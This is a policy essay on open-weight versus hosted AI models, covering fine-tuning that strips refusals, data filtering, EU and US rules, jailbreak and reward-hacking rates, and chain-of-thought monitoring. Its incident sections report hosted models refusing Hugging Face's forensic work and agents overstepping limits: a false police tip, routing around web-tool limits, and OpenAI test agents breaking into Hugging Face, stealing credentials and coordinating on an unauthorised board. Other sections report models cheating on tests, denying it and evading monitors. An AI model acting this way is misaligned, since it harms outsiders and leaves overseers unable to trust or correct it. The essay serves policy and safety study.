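The second term is above zero because people already have other models, search engines and textbooks.

The reasoning is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one. But the answer then depends on when the comparison is made. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models of mid-2025. A year later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 could complete about 11 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network before stalling. A developer with a similar model could now argue that it adds little to what is already available, even though the same model would have looked alarming in 2025 and would be just as useful to an attacker today.

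Rules that compare each release only with models already public also let small increases in risk add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous biology, experts start to worry at 60, and a regulator allows any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best model already public. Seven releases could raise the score from 40 to 61 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

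The choice of comparison also affects how risky an open model looks. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified copy of gpt-oss with rivals' models that they had not retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. Comparing an open model with a hosted one can make the open model look less risky than it is, because the hosted model's provider can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, and attackers may then lose the help it gives them now.

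The most serious problem is that the least careful developer sets the baseline for judging how much risk a new model adds. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Every other developer can then say that its own model adds no risk. An absolute limit on risk would avoid this only if it bound nearly every capable developer. Otherwise, careful developers would hold back useful models while equally dangerous ones circulated anyway.

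### How easily do refusals come off?

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse some requests, and a little more training can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that in 2024 Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten examples could be enough, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The method worked on both the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

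*The Open-Weight Paradox* is only partly right to conclude that restricting distribution leaves the underlying weakness untouched. A provider that sells fine-tuning has the same weakness as the publisher of an open-weight model, but only the provider can inspect the training examples, keep its classifiers running on the modified model and shut the model down. These checks aren't perfect, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem.

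Later work has not been more encouraging. In 2025 AISI reported that a few dozen examples could undo even training designed to resist tampering, within minutes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance after at least one kind of modification. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers also tested some with 32 and 70 billion.

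The effort needed to remove a model's guardrails matters less than it seems, because only one person has to do the work. The developer of one free tool said people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, and users had downloaded such models 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Many of those users were probably just annoyed by unnecessary refusals. But a novice who could never retrain a model can download one that somebody else has modified. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that such models had almost no guardrails left.

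A rule that open-weight models must refuse dangerous requests would therefore do little to stop anyone determined to get around it. It would still help prevent accidents and misuse by people who don't bother to look for a modified version.

### Training a model to resist

Some researchers try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one family of methods, called circuit breaking, they train the model so that harmful topics scramble its internal processing, which should leave less for an attacker to recover.

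The inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence withstood only several hundred steps when outsiders tested it. The inventors may have tried too few kinds of attack, or tuned the attacks badly. A regulator that relied on developers' own figures would therefore overestimate the protection.

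### Leaving the dangerous material out

Knowledge that a model never had is harder to restore. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before they train a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI (an AI research group), AISI and Oxford, reports the most thorough early test of this on language models.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training,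 and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly wore away circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

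The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. An attacker who already has the right document gains less from a model, but may still need help understanding the document.

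These models were already far weaker than the leading ones in 2025. They handled only text, had no chat training, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would stop a strong model from helping someone in a laboratory. A better model might also work out some of the missing facts from the remaining training data.

### What would it cost to put back?

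Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the Deep Ignorance filtering for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may be the real obstacle. They used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a research project that had cost over $200,000, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

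That obstacle is much smaller for specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This filter worked better on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter mostly harmed predictions about retroviruses, so it gave less protection against other viruses.

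Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even in the largest model. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could download them. The researchers measured prediction but did not test whether the restored models would help anyone design a virus.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go beyond filtering. They removed medical text from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and at regular intervals during training they pushed the model away from predicting some of that text correctly. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo this as to undo filtering alone. In their smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as much, so the method may be more useful in larger models.

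Even after this twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, not how well it answered questions. They did not test larger models or any dangerous subject.

Filtering can also fail if the developer removes too little data. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar one without the cut. This would have satisfied a law that merely required developers to filter their data. It would be better to require a result, such as a limit on how well the model performs in the filtered subject after an independent tester has done a set amount of hostile fine-tuning.

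Even a thorough developer has to find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and passages, because dangerous text often appears in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers dangerous knowledge into particular parameters during training and deletes those parameters afterwards, an alternative for when the labels marking dangerous text are unreliable. A developer could then keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one.

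### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not they charge for them. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video.

The Act exempts open-weight models from some duties if the developer uses a free and open licence and publishes information about the model's structure and use. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, normally those above the 10²⁵ threshold.

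| Duty | Exempt open-weight model | Open-weight model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | No | Yes |

Above the line, a developer has the same duties whether it hosts its model or publishes it. Some of these duties suit open weights badly. Guarding a file against theft achieves little after it has been published, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will miss most incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open models are hard to monitor and puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on them.

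Below the threshold, developers largely decide for themselves what to disclose about safety. Nearly all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, a page describing the model, but about a quarter had no fields devoted to safety. Many cards included only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any test. More popular models were no better documented.

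The larger gap concerns people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which normally means using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that would be about 183 billion tokens of training. The strongest attack in the paper used 305 million, about 600 times fewer, and removing refusals takes far less training than that.

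The high computation threshold exempts thousands of companies that adapt a model to their own documents, few of which do anything dangerous. But the amount of computation is a poor way to distinguish them from someone who strips out safeguards. It would be better to base the rule on the kind of change made, for example by covering anyone who publishes a copy they have deliberately trained to comply with dangerous requests. Regulators could not enforce this against anonymous hobbyists, but they could against the sites and companies that host such copies. Even when a modification falls outside the rule, other laws may still apply to the person who uses the modified model or to a product built on it.

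### When is this better than controlling access?

Unlike access controls, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights limits every copy, wherever it runs. A model whose training data was well filtered is no better at bioweapons on a laptop in a country with no AI law, and the developer doesn't have to check users' identities or read their conversations.

The same property means that filtering limits all users equally. Anthropic can serve a vaccine researcher and an anonymous stranger differently from the same weights, but a filtered model lacks the same information about viruses whoever is using it. A host could make up for this by giving vetted users access to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Mistakes in filtering also take longer to fix than mistakes in a classifier. A developer may not discover that its filter missed something until the end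 of a long training run, and correcting the mistake would not change copies already in circulation.

Filtering seems better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. Much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is knowledge of specific facts from a limited set of documents. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove, and a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't fix one either. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether filtering can remove the dangerous skills without losing the useful ones. This is a serious limitation because most of the capabilities that alarmed officials in 2026 were in cybersecurity.

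Filtering could also protect hosted models when access controls fail, since someone who stole the weights would get a model without the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic can't fully use this protection while Fable and Mythos share weights, because the vetted customers who apply for Mythos want much of what a filter would remove.

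## Do rules on behaviour make access controls unnecessary?

Developers can't filter hacking skill out of a model without losing programming skill too, so a capable model will usually be able to do some harm. A government could accept this, let anyone have the model, and regulate what it does and what people do with it. Much of the law already works this way. For example, shops sell kitchen knives without asking how buyers will use them, and the police arrest people who stab someone.

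Rules on behaviour differ in who has to obey them and in how anyone would prove a breach.

| Kind of rule | Who must comply | What shows a breach | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for how a model behaves | The company that develops or offers the model | Test results, logs of use | A regulator, or a buyer with the standard in its contract |
| Duty to test and report | Large developers | Missing, late or false documents | The European Commission, state attorneys general |
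| Law on use | Anyone | Traces of the harm, such as stolen money | Police, consumer agencies, victims in court |

### Standards for the model

China has gone furthest in setting binding standards for what a model may produce. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to stop it from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

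China's content rules show that a government can write a behaviour standard precise enough to test, but they are much less effective once people can download the model. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, so in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a copy it had retrained to answer them. Chinese regulators can punish DeepSeek for its own app's answers, but they have little power over Perplexity.

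The United States and the EU have no general equivalent, and developers there mostly write their own standards.

### Duties to test and report

The EU, California and New York regulate how developers manage risk more than how their models behave. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, the shortest being two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which in practice means controlling access to it.

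California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for a report and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that.

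A breach of these laws is fairly easy to prove because the evidence is mostly paperwork. The attorney general can compare a developer's published safety framework with what the company did. But developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little can comply even if its model behaves badly.

California also defines a critical incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many early warnings would not meet this definition.

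### Laws on use

Someone who uses a model to empty someone else's bank account has committed theft, whether the model was hosted or downloaded. Businesses are also responsible for the AI they use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle such a case.

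In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) makes a good case for building on laws like these. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and supports open-weight models. He points out that people, not the model, decide which data it can reach, which tools it can use and whether it needs approval before acting. He wants each person to answer for the decisions they control.

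A coding agent, for example, may produce a command that deletes a company's database. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions that the agent's builder and the database's owner set. In Buytaert's scheme, product builders would be responsible for permissions and users for deliberate misuse. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, and sites such as Hugging Face for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it.

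Rules on behaviour can take into account that the same answer may be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. They also don't restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Stout argues that defenders need cheap models on billions of devices, for jobs such as spotting phishing emails, and that a $200-a-month subscription can't meet that need. A limit on who may have a model would affect defenders as well as criminals.

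Buytaert once wanted a Food and Drug Administration for software, but changed his mind because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has a great many. He now prefers to compare AI with cars, where the rules cover manufacturers, drivers and even bars, which can lose their licences or be sued for serving drunk customers. Those rules also include an access control, the driving licence. States require one as well as banning dangerous driving, because they may not be able to enforce the ban until someone has been killed.

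### When punishment comes too late

A fine deters a rational offender only if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from the crime

Suppose a gang expects to make $1 million from an attack and has a 2% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, which the gang doesn't have. Prison adds to the deterrent, but very little if the gang lives in a country that won't extradite its members. Some offenders, such as a terrorist who expects to die, don't weigh the penalty at all.

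Companies are easier to deter because they can be found and have assets to lose. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $10 billion and its model contributes to $1 trillion of damage, liability covers at most 1% of the loss, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Insurance or a mandatory standard can partly correct this, but compensation can't reverse harms such as deaths in a pandemic.

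Buytaert accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible, and he would let a government block a release in exceptional cases. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Blocking wouldn't do that if people could get the model from another country. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, so ordinary fraud wouldn't count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

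The disagreement is mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. A government can reasonably wait for clear evidence about a hosted model, since it can order the provider to withdraw the model later, but with an open-weight model that evidence may come after the weights are out. Buytaert's standard therefore suits hosted models better than the open-weight models he wants to protect. His second condition is sensible for both, because a ban that only sends people to another supplier has drawbacks and almost no benefit.

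### How often do safeguards fail?

A behaviour standard is useful only if someone can measure whether models meet it. For jailbreaks, the measurements are fairly good and the trend is encouraging. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the AI Security Institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement.

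Larger public tests have followed. The security startup Gray Swan, which publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, held a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after

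*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

attempts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra (hardest to break) | 0.3% | 231 |
| All models together | 2.8% | 25 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (easiest to break) | 11.4% | 6 |

Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers differ. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model, so either many gave up early or skill matters a lot. A typical customer would probably do worse than the table suggests, and an expert would probably do much better.

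The 231 attempts are an obstacle only on a hosted model, where the provider can detect the repeated attempts. Someone with a private copy can instead retrain it to stop refusing. A legal limit on the jailbreak rate would therefore protect people mainly when a provider controlled users' access to the model.

### How often do models cheat?

Gray Swan also tests whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work. This is called reward hacking. Models differ widely in this, even within one company.

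| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's new Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are both closed, cheated even more often, so keeping a model on a server doesn't stop it from cheating.

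A regulator could use such figures to set a limit, say cheating in no more than 5% of runs. Astra and Fable 5.2 would pass and Neon would fail. But the rate depends heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being warned, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test.

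Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs it checked from a test called Cybench, whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of apparently successful runs. The two figures measure different things, but a company choosing how to prove its compliance could pick a method that finds less cheating. Asking a model whether it cheated isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK test cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it afterwards.

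Tests like Gray Swan's are still worth requiring, since a model that cheats in half its runs is worse than one that cheats in 1%. An independent body should choose the tasks and keep them private, as Gray Swan does, so developers can't train for them.

### Models that are harder to watch

Tests before release can't cover every situation an agent will encounter, so companies also monitor agents while they work. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text the agent writes while reasoning. If the agent writes that it plans to delete files to hide a mistake, the monitor can stop it before it deletes them.

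Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning appears in the text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Recent models told to break out of weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions.

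OpenAI's researchers expect this to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better silently. Later training, by trial and error or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies. But developers rely on better text prediction and these kinds of later training to make models more capable, so a developer may have to give up some capability to keep its model easy to monitor.

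Every kind of behaviour rule is harder to enforce when an AI's written reasoning is incomplete. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Suppose an agent transfers a customer's money to the wrong account. A court may want to know whether the agent misread a number or ignored an instruction, because that affects whether its operator should have foreseen the problem. If the written reasoning is incomplete, the court has only the agent's actions as evidence.

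Continuous monitoring also requires someone to run the monitor and keep the logs. A regulator can require this of a company that hosts a model for its customers, even an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. It has no practical way to make a criminal who runs the model at home do the same. Honest users can monitor open-weight models more fully than hosted ones, because they can read all of the model's written reasoning, which providers of hosted models often hide or summarise.

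### When the user is not the problem

Vetting does nothing when the person is trustworthy and the model does something they didn't want.

In October 2026 Anthropic described several such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

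In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. Claude wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description.

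The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The police tip looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions. A more detailed behaviour standard might have prevented it, but would do less to stop a model from working around restrictions.

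No identity check would have helped, because the user was Anthropic. Limiting access to the strongest models wouldn't have helped either, since anyone can use Haiku. California's law probably didn't require Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt.

A more serious case involved the UK AI Security Institute, as trustworthy a user as any vetting programme could hope for. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models similarly broke into Hugging Face during a test.

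Hosting was more useful than vetting in these cases because it left records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude broke into outside companies' systems during tests built by a partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January, which was discovered only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. A government would have needed Anthropic's records to run this search, and would have had no central records for copies of an open-weight model.

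After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This restricts what the model can reach, whoever is using it. Operators of downloaded models can cut off access in the same way, and have reason to here, since few companies want their own agent breaking into someone else's server. Buytaert's approach works best in cases like this, where the person who controls the permissions also wants the agent to behave.

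But an agent's mistakes can also harm people other than its operator. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's test, and a company in a hurry may give an agent more freedom than the people it affects would accept. Operators would have a reason to be more careful if they were liable for what their agents do to outsiders, but that requires knowing who the operator is. Anthropic could trace the tip to its own test and tell the police. If the agent had been running on a downloaded copy of K3, the police might never have found out who was running it.

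## Who pays for restricted access?

Access controls often burden those who have done nothing wrong, including researchers, countries, and companies that compete with the gatekeeper. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI eventually traced the attack to one of its own tests. But Hugging Face's staff had to investigate before they knew this, and the hosted models they tried first refused much of the work.

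### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it reduced their refusals and left off the safeguard classifiers it runs for customers. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. The accounts by OpenAI (2026) and Hugging Face describe four main stages:

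1. The models found an unknown flaw in the package server and exploited it. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
2. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym.
3. They used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processes data, which let them run their own code on its servers.
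4. They collected login credentials, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, and took test solutions from a production database.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) lists 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI concluded that they were fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face found that they had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

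After Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the intrusion, staff wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from the attacker's log. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work".

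The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The analysis took hours instead of days.

Some news reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also used the model to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and doesn't name the model that helped with detection.

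Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but it was more cautious in its disclosure. There it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turns this advice into a practical guide.

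The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026). That is true but incomplete. In this case, the attackers were unrestricted because OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards for a test. Keeping GLM-5.2 off the internet would not have stopped them, and it would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it turned to when it had to find an alternative.

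### Would trusted access have helped?

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that American companies should keep their safeguards but replace a single refusal policy for everyone with "controlled capability allocation". This approach is the best reply to the defenders' complaint, because it would let Hugging Face analyse an exploit without giving everyone the same help.

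Defenders need approval before an attack starts. Even Anthropic's two-day approval target for its Defense tier is slow for someone whose servers are under attack. The whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about five days. Many companies won't apply in advance because they don't expect to need access. Providers could set up an emergency route that lets defenders analyse existing attack logs but not write new attack code.

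Trusted access also doesn't remove the second reason for using GLM-5.2, because an approved customer still sends the log, with any working passwords in it, to an outside company. A self-hosted model avoids this, but a small firm may not have the hardware or staff to run one.

The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm, since it had a good alternative and the computers to run it. A hospital facing the same refusals might have lost days. But this is one case, and nobody seems to have counted how many investigations safeguards have blocked or delayed.

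### What auditors can't learn by asking questions

Outside researchers face a similar problem to Hugging Face's staff, because safeguards can block their tests too. Even without safeguards, they can learn only a limited amount by sending prompts and reading answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough audit also needs access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the company built and deployed it.

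| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse harmful requests? | Prompts and answers |
| What could it do if someone removed its refusals? | Permission to fine-tune it, or a version without safeguards |
| Does a hidden trigger change its behaviour? | Its weights or internal activity |
| Had it seen the test questions during training? | The training data |
| Did the company act on warning signs? | Internal logs and documents |

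Hidden triggers show why prompts alone are a weak tool. Suppose a back door opens for one in a million of the prompts an auditor might try. After 10,000 random prompts, the chance of having missed it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the answer, and use those calculations to search for the trigger instead of guessing. The search can still fail, but it is much more likely to succeed than guessing.

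None of this requires a download. A provider can let approved researchers fine-tune a copy on its servers, or show them the model's internal activity through a special API. It can also invite them to its offices, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked there for a total of six days. They examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning from June 26 to July 13. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

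The evidence for this investigation was in OpenAI's records, which neither an ordinary API customer nor someone with a downloaded copy of the model could have seen. But OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in, and it controlled the redactions. Companies with something to hide are the least likely to invite an audit. A law could fix this by giving auditors a right of access and having someone other than the developer choose them.

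Academic research is harder to accommodate. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academics, himself included (Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). An auditor usually knows what to look for, but a scientist may not know which part of a model matters until an experiment goes wrong. Other scientists also need to repeat the experiment, perhaps years later, when the provider may have retired the model. TamperBench modified 21 open-weight models without needing permission from each developer. A study like that would be much slower, and perhaps impossible, on hosted models.

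### Countries that depend on someone else's models

Few countries can build a leading model, so most have to download one or use a foreign company's. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models would deepen this dependence and push people toward unmonitored channels. The evidence for the dependence is much better than the evidence that people would move to unmonitored channels.

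Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions that offer AI chips. China and the United States had 49 between them, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers sort countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with none. The count is crude because it leaves out private data centres and because one region may have far more chips than another. But Gomes also cites Epoch AI's estimates of computing performance, which show an even stronger concentration.

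Gomes cites chip smuggling and Gartner's survey about employees who use banned AI tools as evidence that restrictions shift use to unmonitored channels. Both suggest that people get around restrictions, but neither shows how much use moved because a government restricted a model, or whether the move caused more harm than the restriction prevented. Researchers could test for such a shift by comparing traffic to open-weight models before, during and after the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, although the launch of other models in the same weeks would complicate the comparison.

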